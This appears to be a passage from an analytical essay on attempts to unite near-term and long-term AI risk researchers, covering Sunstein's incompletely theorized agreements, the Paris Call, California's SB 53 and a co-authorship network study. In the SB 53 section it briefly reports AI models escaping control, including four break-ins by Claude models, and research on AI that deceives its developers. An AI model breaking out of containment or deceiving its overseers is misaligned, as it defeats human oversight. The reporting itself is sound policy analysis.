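In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observed that people in legal disputes try to agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without having to agree on fundamental principles. They offer no more theory than the case requires. If they get stuck on an abstract question, they move to a more specific one.

One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. One person may think humans have duties to nature itself, another that losing species disrupts ecosystems people depend on, and a third that an obscure plant may one day provide a medicine. All three can support the same law. A judge can then stop a builder from draining a rare frog's last pond without deciding whose reason is right.

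Unlike the parties to Rawls's overlapping consensus, the people Sunstein describes may not share a general principle. But Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also described agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech", which help people to write a constitution. Agreements on particular practices matter more once people have to live under that constitution. Stix and Maas wanted agreements on particular policies, and considered agreement on phrases alone a failure.

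Judges also have to reach a decision because the parties to a case are waiting for one, whereas two groups of researchers can lobby separately. Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1996) suggested that people often agree on outcomes without agreeing on reasons outside the law too, including in democratic debate. Even so, Stix and Maas first had to show why the two camps should want such an agreement.

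### The argument for a united front

Their first premise is that division weakens a community's influence on policy. Officials who watch experts quarrel may start to treat them as competing interest groups rather than as people with useful knowledge. If the quarrel is public and bitter, officials may trust neither side.

The second premise is that time is short. In 2021 AI policy was new, and governments were still choosing which problems to regulate and how. Stix and Maas expected these choices to become harder to change, and worried that people who see AI as an arms race between countries might organise first. Their premise adds a time limit to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument from persistence.

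The deadline for influencing AI policy has turned out to be flexible. The basic structure of the EU AI Act settled early, but legislators then had to add to it because of ChatGPT, and California passed its first law on the most capable models in 2025. Because new technology can reopen a debate that seemed closed, people who miss one chance to influence policy may get another. This makes it less urgent to sign an agreement they have not thought through.

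*Bridging the gap* then sorts the disagreements between the camps into three kinds, in what Stix and Maas call only an indicative sketch.

- Epistemic disagreements concern evidence, and how much uncertainty people will accept before they act. For example, one researcher may see a failure in a present system as a small demonstration of a future danger, while another thinks the comparison is unjustified.
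- Normative disagreements concern what people value, such as how much weight to give future generations.
- Pragmatic disagreements concern what policy can achieve. Some people doubt that present problems have lasting effects, or that rules written now will suit later technology.

Stix and Maas thought the pragmatic disagreements mattered most and were often exaggerated. They argued that present harms can leave a society more vulnerable to later dangers, and that few people seem firmly committed to the view that policy work should wait, though they offered no survey to support this second claim. They admitted that some epistemic disagreements might be hard to resolve, and thought Sunstein's method would help with these. The method suits disputes that are delaying something urgent and that nobody can settle soon.

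The two parts of this reasoning are in tension. If the disagreements are mostly exaggerated, people might clear them up by talking, and would have less need to suspend them. Suspending them makes more sense if they are deep, but an agreement that ignores deep disagreements is more likely to break down.

### Three historical cases

Stix and Maas supported their first premise by citing one field they thought had suffered from division and two groups of scientists that had gained from cooperation.

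The divided field was nanotechnology. The engineer Eric Drexler had popularised it in the 1980s with a vision of tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule, and had warned that machines able to copy themselves might get out of control. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, replied that such machines were impossible. In their final exchange, published in a chemistry magazine in December 2003, Smalley accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". According to the scholars whom Stix and Maas cite, media coverage turned a complicated field into a fight between two irreconcilable sides.

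This is very like the dispute over superintelligence, with a well-known practitioner complaining that talk of a distant catastrophe was harming the field. But it is poor evidence that a divided field loses influence. Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law that authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. Little of that money went to the research Drexler wanted. One faction may have lost influence because of the quarrel while the other did well, and a faction that expects to win has little reason to unite with its rival.

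The 1975 Asilomar conference is a better example. Around 140 people, mostly biologists, met in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead under containment that matched the risk, and that a few should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines the next year. The organisers had limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, so the participants did set some large moral questions aside to agree on rules.

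However, most of the conference participants wanted the rules for the same reason, to stop dangerous organisms from escaping. Many also ran laboratories and could apply the rules themselves, while most people who study AI policy have no control over the companies that build AI. Critics later complained that, by setting questions aside, the conference had reduced a debate about altering life to a technical one about containment.

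In the third case, American scientists opposed defences against nuclear missiles. They argued that if one country built such defences, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them. They took this argument to officials in Washington and to Soviet scientists, and in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited the defences. According to Stix and Maas, the scientists succeeded because they agreed on concrete goals, framed the issue in ethical terms and had contacts on both sides. The high cost of the defences also helped, as did protests by Americans who lived near the proposed missile sites.

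The treaty shows that a cohesive group of experts can change policy. But American experts were divided, and prominent ones such as the physicist Edward Teller wanted missile defences. The group succeeded by defeating these experts rather than joining them. Its members also persuaded officials using a shared theory of how defences would affect an arms race. The case therefore supports unity but not setting theory aside, and only Asilomar gives some support to both.

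### Four areas for joint policy

Stix and Maas named four areas where the camps could support the same policies. They gave each camp's reasons in the first and last areas but said less about the other two, so the table fills in the reasons there from elsewhere in the literature.

| Area | Reason for people focused on near-term concerns | Reason for people focused on long-term concerns |
|---|---|---|
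| Norms for publishing AI research | Criminals and propagandists can misuse published models | A habit of publishing everything could spread dangerous advanced AI |
| Military uses of AI | Weapons may fail to tell soldiers from civilians | An arms race could lead countries to build AGI carelessly |
| Integrity of public debate | False content misleads voters | A society that cannot agree on facts will respond badly to a catastrophe |
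| Protection from manipulation and surveillance | Companies and governments influence people without being accountable | One group could use the same tools to keep its values in force indefinitely |

In the military case, the camps were already working together. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its concern about extinction, had campaigned for years alongside human rights groups against autonomous weapons, but they had not obtained a treaty by the time the paper appeared.

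Stix and Maas also expected joint policies to last longer. A rule that both camps support cannot depend on AI becoming far more capable, but it should still make sense if that happens. They mention a California law that requires certain automated accounts to identify themselves as bots. This requirement makes sense for a simple program that posts slogans, and would make at least as much sense for a system that could out-argue any human.

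### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 shows how two sets of reasons can support one publication policy. GPT-2 was a language model that could continue almost any text, often convincingly. In February, OpenAI described the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but published only a much smaller version. It said people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, while it and outside partners studied the risks.

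People could agree on OpenAI's schedule for releasing GPT-2 without discussing how soon AGI might arrive. Those concerned about present harms could support it because it gave others time to prepare for fake news and automated harassment. Those concerned about superintelligence had no reason to fear GPT-2 itself, but could welcome the practice in deciding how to publish AI research. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said that researchers would eventually need norms for publishing some kinds of work.

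They would probably have disagreed about access. A researcher who studies bias needs to examine the full model, so withholding it delays the discovery of present harms. A researcher who worries about more powerful successors might think the delay worthwhile. Their reasons for withholding the model also depended on different facts. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and two young computer scientists had already published their own copy of the full model. This weakened the case for withholding GPT-2 to prevent misuse, but not the case for using a fairly harmless model to practise for more powerful ones.

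Much of the opposition came from machine-learning researchers who thought that science should be open, or that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get publicity. An agreement between the near-term and long-term camps would not have persuaded them. Their dispute with OpenAI was closer to the debate Baum wanted about whether researchers should let social effects influence their work.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. If a coalition never says why it supports a restriction, a company can more easily use the restriction for another purpose.

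### Limits that Stix and Maas concede

Stix and Maas did not recommend their method for every policy, and they described three ways in which it could go wrong.

An incompletely theorized agreement may be brittle. Since the parties have not explained their reasons to one another, they cannot predict which new question they will disagree on. Access to GPT-2 is one such question.

It may also end a useful debate too early. Suppose the camps agree to support a law that makes companies publish the results of their own safety tests. With more discussion, both might have preferred to let officials run the tests. But once the law has passed, politicians may consider the problem solved. Stix and Maas therefore saw their method as temporary and wanted the deeper discussion to continue. They also acknowledged that they were assuming AI policy was urgent and the disputes were hard to resolve, and that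 others might reject both assumptions.

Finally, the parties may agree only on vague principles. Stix and Maas contrasted a scheme that certifies products after specified safety tests with a statement that developers should behave responsibly. They thought the statement would be the worst possible outcome, because it would discourage people from debating their principles without producing a policy.

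### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security shows how hard it is to avoid this last problem. Heads of government and of AI companies signed it on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four other organisations, and says more could still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated the next day, lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies.

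| Subject | What the signatories promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Which models, which tests and who decides |
| Test results | Signatories will publish findings in a standard format | Which findings are too sensitive to publish |
| Shutdown | Developers will be able to stop models within their control, even during training | What should trigger a stop |
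| Incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting | Whether they need a new mechanism at all |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | When these will open |

The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is fairly concrete, since an inspector could check whether a company has one. Most of the other promises fall between a policy and a principle. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that a French safety group, CeSIA, thought the declaration was too weak, and pointed out that it set no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The wording also varies between versions. The Canadian version describes a consensus on the need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the version in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification.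 Neither version explains how verification would work.

By Stix and Maas's standard, the Paris Call has mostly failed so far, although its signatories have had less than a month to add details. It is also a limited test of their proposal, because it hardly tries to bring the two camps together. It emphasises the dangers of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of losing control over AI, but doesn't mention discrimination, privacy or unemployment. Three of the four organisations that signed alongside the governments and companies work on AI safety, and the fourth is a foreign-policy institute.

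Other recent statements bring in more people. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations, warns of engineered pandemics in the same sentence as mass unemployment, the manipulation of children and human rights violations. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has endorsements from American trade unions and religious organisations as well as the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful systems. These are real agreements across the divide, but a union and a safety group can both want international red lines or human control of AI and still disagree about what governments should prohibit.

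### California's SB 53

SB 53 is a better test because it is a binding law and a mixed coalition campaigned for it. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The state Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7 (California Legislature, 2025), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

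The bill had three sponsors. Secure AI Project works on the risks of advanced AI. Encode began in 2020 as a student campaign against a California plan to replace cash bail with risk-scoring software, the kind of software that Crawford and Calo had criticised. It later took up catastrophic risks too. Economic Security California Action campaigns for a fairer distribution of economic power.

The sponsors emphasised different parts of the bill. In a joint letter to legislators in August 2025, Encode AI (2025) and its allies argued that the benefit of avoiding catastrophic harm greatly outweighed the cost. They discussed the safety provisions in detail and turned last to CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and small companies. Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) begins with the bill's plan to "democratize access to the computing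 power used for artificial intelligence" and mentions safety second. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, made both arguments at a hearing that CalMatters transcribed.

The table gives the reasons in the August letter and what happened to each provision afterwards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| Provision | Stated reason | Later changes |
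|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Companies manage severe risks without having to tell the public how | Full duties only above $500 million in revenue, up from $100 million |
| Reports of serious incidents | Governments need more evidence about uncertain risks | Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause harm |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Dangerous conduct may not break any existing law | Contractors lost their protection |
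| Independent audits from 2030 | Someone should check that companies follow their plans | Removed |
| CalCompute | Academics and start-ups cannot afford enough computing power | Kept, but only if the state funds it |

Economic Security California Action and the safety groups therefore had partly separate goals. In the kind of agreement Sunstein describes, people support the same measure for different reasons. Here, some groups seem to have supported a package because each wanted a different part of it, which is closer to a political trade. A trade can work just as well, but it doesn't show that the two camps want the same policies.

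The safety provisions may be an example of what Stix and Maas had in mind. The signatories of the August letter came from organisations including Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might deceive their developers; the Existential Risk Observatory; California's main federation of trade unions; a council of iron workers; and Common Sense Media, which advises parents about technology. The iron workers may have had different reasons from Redwood Research, but the letter gives only one shared set of reasons, so it is impossible to tell. Two of the best-known centres of research on present harms, the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru's DAIR, are not among the signatories.

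Some groups also backed the bill before it took its final form. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed Oakland Privacy, which campaigns against surveillance, as a supporter of an earlier version that dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute. In July 2025, Wiener announced amendments containing most of the transparency rules, and Encode AI welcomed the amendments as a "trust-but-verify" approach.

People concerned about bias gained little from the law. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. An employee who discovers that a model discriminates against black job applicants would have to rely on older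 whistleblower laws. Labour organisations get three of the 14 seats on the body that plans the CalCompute cluster, and groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates another three, but the law doesn't guarantee the cluster any money.

The safety groups also lost some of what they wanted. Both camps could easily support independent audits, but legislators dropped them to meet objections from business. They also narrowed the reporting rules, so a developer generally has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Anthropic would apparently not have had to report the four break-ins by Claude models that it described in 2026, although they are some of the best evidence so far about the risk the law addresses. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments, so the published list of supporters may overstate their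 support for the final text.

Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it, and OpenAI preferred a national policy, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

SB 1047, Wiener's broader 2024 predecessor to SB 53, helps to test Stix and Maas's first premise, that a united community has more influence. A Senate Judiciary Committee analysis shows that the two bills had similar sponsors. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety backed SB 1047, as did labour organisations. Newsom vetoed it, then appointed a group of experts to recommend a policy, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report.

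The coalition changed little between the two bills, so its unity cannot explain why one failed and the other passed. That unity may have helped both bills reach the governor. But the second bill required much less of companies and followed recommendations from experts Newsom had chosen himself.

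## Who read and cited the papers

Campaigners and legislators seldom credit academic papers, so it is hard to trace what effect the case for common ground had outside universities. The coalition behind SB 53, for example, could have formed without any of its members having read Stix and Maas. Reviews, citations and co-authorship records give some idea of who read the papers.

### The first readers

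Prunkl and Whittlestone presented *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* in New York in February 2020, and people on both the near-term and long-term sides wrote about it the following month. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a nonprofit that teaches the public about AI ethics, published a summary on 9 March that called the paper "much needed". The institute thought each side took a reductionist view of the other's work and so missed research it could have used. It also compared the paper's approach to the one the institute had followed in public consultations that contributed to the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI.

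Five days later, Michael Aird posted a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can, many of whom worry about advanced AI. In *[Link and commentary] Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (MichaelA, 2020), he doubted that the paper's examples would have lasting effects, but strongly agreed that researchers should learn more about one another's motives. He also objected to the paper's name for the whole community, "AI ethics and society", because it did not seem to cover technical safety work.

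Aird's post received a score of 18 and no comments. Aird mentioned that Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, had also summarised the paper, so at least two people on the long-term side had read it carefully within weeks. Neither the Montreal summary nor Aird's post led to a public exchange between the camps.

Gabriel's paper on alignment attracted interest from people working in that field. Someone shared its abstract on the AI Alignment Forum before reading the whole paper. The Future of Life Institute interviewed Gabriel about the paper in its podcast episode *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment*.

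The Montreal institute's website also carried a summary of *Bridging the gap* in February 2021, but Stix and Maas wrote the summary themselves, so it is evidence of publicity rather than readership. We Count, a project on AI and inclusion at the Inclusive Design Research Centre, lists the paper on its website, which is a small sign of interest from people concerned with present harms.

Responses from fairness researchers are hard to find, though they did respond to other work from the long-term side. Raji and Dobbe wrote a detailed criticism of the Concrete Problems agenda, and many others objected to two public warnings in 2023, the Future of Life Institute's letter and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. Ryan Calo, who had written the 2016 *Nature* article with Crawford, objected to the extinction statement, saying that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by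 worsening inequality, making information less reliable, and using up natural resources.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the Swedish mathematician Häggström reports that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected them equally from both. He found that safety researchers rarely complained about ethicists' work, only about being told to stop talking about extinction. He says his sympathies lie mostly with safety, and he drew on his reading and conversations rather than a systematic count.

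If he is right, the case for common ground had less to offer fairness researchers than safety researchers. Many safety researchers already accepted that present harms matter, so they could agree with the papers without giving up much. Fairness researchers who thought the long-term camp took attention and money from their work had more to lose from an alliance. But many fairness researchers may never have come across the papers, so their silence doesn't show that they were unpersuaded.

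### What citation counts include

Citation counts for the same paper differ because indexes collect references in different ways. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, says of its citation service in *Cited-by* that publishers who do not deposit their reference lists will miss the citations in their own works, which is likely to lower their counts by at least 20 percent. Google Scholar collects references from the web, including theses and reports, and usually finds more citations. Aird's post and the Montreal summary would add nothing to Crossref's count, although their writers engaged with the paper more closely than many people who cite it.

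A citation total also shows little about why people cited a paper. Springer Nature's page for *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* lists five later articles that cite it.

| Subject of the citing article | Journal | Year |
|---|---|---|
| AI hype and its social and environmental costs | *AI and Ethics* | 2024 |
| What the public thinks of AI in defence | *AI & Society* | 2024 |
| Responsible AI | *Scientific Reports* | 2023 |
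| The dispute over short- and long-term risks | *AI and Ethics* | 2023 |
| What helps or hinders businesses in adopting AI | *Information Systems Frontiers* | 2023 |

Judging by their titles, only the articles on hype and on the dispute itself are mainly about how people argue over AI's dangers. The articles on defence and business probably cite Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh for background. All five appeared in journals from Springer Nature, which also published the original comment. Researchers in machine learning and fairness publish mostly at conferences, but the list is too short for its lack of conference papers to be evidence that they ignored the argument.

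### Citations among the papers

Several of the papers cite one another. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's comment has 13 references, the first to Baum. The rest come from both camps and include work by Crawford and Calo as well as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the Concrete Problems agenda. The table lists some of these citations, along with three later works.

| Citing work | Papers cited | Use |
|---|---|---|
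| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019 | Baum's first paper | Earlier work on the divide |
| Prunkl and Whittlestone, February 2020 | Baum's first paper; Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh; Parson and colleagues | Examples of how definitions differ |
| Baum, May 2020 | Parson and colleagues | A definition of medium-term AI to examine |
| Sætra and Danaher, 2023 | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh; Stix and Maas | An argument to build on |
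| Häggström, 2024 | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh; Stix and Maas; Sætra and Danaher | Evidence of continuity between the fields, and of a vocabulary to give up |
| Roytburg and Miller, 2025 | None | |

Whittlestone worked at the Cambridge centre that Cave directed, and Maas was also in Cambridge. Citations between people who already know one another's work are weak evidence that an argument has spread. The three later works are more informative, though they are a very small sample.

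Häggström cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh to argue that there is no sharp line between ethics and safety, which he thinks large language models have made more obvious. But he also lists their comment, Stix and Maas's paper, and Sætra and Danaher's as examples of work that uses the terms "near-term" and "long-term", which he wants researchers to abandon. He thought it confusing to call something "long-term" if leading experts expected it within the decade. A well-known forecast in 2020 had put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates were under ten years.

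### Sætra and Danaher's restatement

*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, by Henrik Skaugen Sætra and John Danaher, took up the argument again in 2023, after the two public warnings. They saw some merit in looking for common ground, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had done. They suggested that both sides borrow methods from risk management, which companies and governments use to deal with many different dangers at once.

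A risk manager starts by asking how likely each event is, how much harm it would do and how much anyone could improve control over it. The manager then plots the events on a matrix of likelihood against impact. Sætra and Danaher tentatively placed a few events on the matrix and stressed that a proper assessment might move them.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| AI escapes control and humanity dies out | Low | Very high |
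| Biased systems discriminate | Extremely high | Lower than extinction |
| Data centres harm the environment | High | Medium or low, compared with industries such as construction |

After placing a risk in the matrix, risk managers still have to choose a response. They can tolerate the risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. Someone could therefore accept that AI might cause extinction and still decide to tolerate the risk for now. The pause that the Future of Life Institute called for was a temporary form of termination. Transferring a risk may suit a company that can buy insurance, but a whole society has nobody to transfer it to.

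Sætra and Danaher illustrated their approach with a chemicals company that faces both spills and a long-term threat to its business from its heavy use of energy and carbon. At a meeting, one executive raises the spills and another raises the long-term threat. Well-trained managers would see that both are right and plan for each in proportion to its risk.

The comparison makes the quarrel over AI look easier to resolve than it is. The company has managers with the authority to set a budget for both problems, while no one has that authority over AI research. The people who would suffer from a biased system may not be at the meeting. The matrix also requires people to agree on how likely extinction is, which is the fact most in dispute. If one person puts the chance at one in ten and another at one in a million, they will place extinction in different parts of the matrix, and neither the matrix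 nor Sætra and Danaher's principle of proportion offers a way to decide between them.

Their most useful addition is the distinction between evaluating a risk and the politics of risk. Evaluation concerns how probable and harmful an event is, while the politics concerns who benefits when people talk about it and whose priorities such talk promotes. For example, a critic could accept that AI has a small chance of causing extinction but still believe that companies publicise the danger to seem responsible and avoid strict regulation. A better estimate of the probability would not address that critic's objection. Someone else might distrust the companies just as much and still think the danger deserves research.

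Prunkl and Whittlestone had attributed disagreements to researchers' moral and empirical beliefs. Suspicion of the other side's motives doesn't fit neatly among these, and Sætra and Danaher treated it separately. They also admitted that the line between the two questions is open to dispute, because some scholars think that choosing which risks to measure is already a political act. To such a scholar, filling in a matrix together would seem to concede the main point in advance.

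Sætra and Danaher did not expect everyone to accept the invitation. Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", had said that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres linked longtermism to an ideology rooted in eugenics. For critics like these, Sætra and Danaher turned to Stix and Maas and suggested a limited truce in which both sides support particular measures, such as audits of algorithms or bans on military uses, though they thought the chance of such a truce was perhaps slim. Their paper therefore built on the earlier work mainly for the cases that its own method was least able to handle.

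### Co-authorship between safety and ethics

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the divide in December 2025, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 keywords associated with safety and 102 with ethics. They then used a language model to remove papers that matched a keyword but were about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

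They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. Papers that scored 1 were classed as pure safety, those that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They scored authors the same way, using all of an author's papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| All authors | 9,634 (46.5%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 3,792 (18.3%) |
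| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

The network of collaborations includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Two authors have a tie if they have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves, as the share of ties that join two authors from the same community. That share was 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for ties involving a safety author, and 68.2 percent for ties involving an ethics author.

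The overall figure is higher than both of the others because each tie between the communities counts once in the overall figure but is counted against both communities in their separate figures. In a network of 1,000 ties, these percentages would correspond to about 469 ties between two safety authors, 362 between two ethics authors and 169 between the communities. The overall share within communities is (469 + 362)/1,000, or 83.1 percent. For safety authors it is 469/(469 + 169), or 73.5 percent, and for ethics authors 362/(362 + 169), or 68.2 percent.

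If these authors had kept the same number of ties but formed them without regard to community, about 51 percent would have fallen within a community, compared with the actual 83.1 percent. Roytburg and Miller made this kind of comparison with two null models, which are versions of the network with the pattern of interest scrambled. In the first, they kept every tie and reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random. In the second, they kept each author's number of ties but changed whom the ties connected. They repeated each procedure 1,000 times. The real homophily was higher than either model would plausibly produce.

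### Problems with the measure of homophily

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on one field, but their definitions make this impossible. If two people write a paper that contains only safety keywords, neither can be a pure ethics author, because the paper counts towards both their scores. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can therefore never have a tie, so a network of such authors would have a homophily of 100 percent.

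The 169 cross-community ties in every 1,000 must involve people who published on both sides. Yet the percentages fit together exactly if every tie belongs to one of two groups, with no third group for mixed authors. The calculation seems to have placed each mixed author on one side or the other, perhaps according to where most of their keywords fell. If so, many of the ties counted within a community belong to people who also work in the other field. Mixed authors make up 51 percent of those with at least two papers, which makes it hard to see the two groups as isolated.

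Writing a paper together also makes two authors more likely to get the same label. For an author with only two papers, the joint paper is half the evidence about which community they belong to. Some homophily would therefore appear even if people chose co-authors regardless of field. Neither null model corrects for this, because both break the connection between the joint paper and the labels. A better test would label each author using only the papers they wrote without the other.

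The ties between papers suggest more mixing between fields than the ties between people do. Two papers have a tie if they share an author, and 71.2 percent of these ties join papers from the same field. For safety papers the figure is only 46.5 percent, so more than half of their ties are to ethics papers.

### The authors who connect the fields

According to the study's abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between safety and ethics research. The detailed results give a similar figure, but for authors rather than papers. To get it, the study traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, then counted how many of these chains pass through the best-connected people.

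| Share of chains passing through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the labels are shuffled, the top 5 percent of authors still carry 86.4 percent of the chains, 1.7 points less than in the real network. The difference is statistically significant but small. Prolific researchers with many co-authors connect almost any two groups in a network like this one, so the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics in particular.

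Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connections are fragile, because removing well-connected authors damages them much faster than it does in the null models. But in their figures, the share carried by the top 5 percent falls faster in both null models than in the real network. The share carried by the top 1 percent does drop to zero after they remove 100 authors, but it also drops to zero in both null models. The top 1 percent of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so removing 100 takes out essentially all of them.

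Other results support some separation more firmly. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected by five or fewer ties, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are random. Homophily also rises from 83.1 to 90.7 percent when the 400 best-connected authors are removed, so these authors work across the two groups disproportionately often. However, shared papers still influence the labels in both results.

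The study shows that people who write papers together tend to write about similar things, as most specialists do. A comparison with two other neighbouring fields, such as machine translation and speech recognition, would help to show whether safety and ethics are unusually far apart. Roytburg and Miller suggest two causes for the separation. Ethicists think talk of extinction diverts resources from present harms, while engineers find demands for justice hard to turn into changes to a model. Either could discourage collaboration, but co-authorship records are not enough to tell mutual disapproval from ordinary specialisation.

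### What the network cannot reveal about influence

Years after the papers of 2018 to 2020, researchers in the two fields were still writing mostly with others in their own field. This does not show that the papers failed, because the study was not designed to test that.

The network includes hardly any of the papers themselves. Only Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper appeared at any of the twelve conferences, and the study leaves out journals, where most of the others appeared. The sample also leans towards engineers. The three conferences devoted to ethics, fairness and security published 1,603 papers in these years, so at least three-quarters of the 6,442 papers came from general conferences on machine learning and language processing. Several of the common-ground papers addressed philosophers and lawyers, who often publish elsewhere.

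Keywords add another source of error. A paper can match a word without belonging to the community that uses it, and an ethics paper that discusses loss of control without using the listed keywords would not count as mixed. These errors are possible even though two graduate researchers, one from each field, reviewed the lists, and Roytburg and Miller tested their filter on 225 hand-labelled papers.

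Co-authorship would not reflect most of the effects the papers were meant to have. A fairness researcher could read Stix and Maas, stop dismissing safety work and testify for a law on outside audits without writing a paper with a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because it records active collaboration, and they acknowledge that it can miss ideas that pass between fields through reading. A study of citations would be more likely to detect those.

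The dates are the largest obstacle. The data begin in 2020, after Baum, Krakovna, Parson and colleagues, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had made their case, so there is no earlier period for comparison. The main results also combine all the years up to 2025. Even a rise in homophily after 2020 would be hard to interpret, because the success of language models brought many new people into both fields, and most of them may never have heard of the papers. The separation might have been greater without the papers, or it might have been the same.

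Roytburg and Miller's references are a more direct sign of limited reach. They include later work co-written by Prunkl and by Cave, but none of the papers that had argued for common ground. One reference list is not enough to judge how well known the earlier papers are in the wider field. Roytburg and Miller still give much of the same advice. They recommend joint conference tracks and workshops, much as Prunkl and Whittlestone had in 2020, along with shared tests that would require a model to be both fair and hard to manipulate. They also want ethics researchers to use interpretability methods from safety research, and safety researchers to consult affected people as ethics researchers do.
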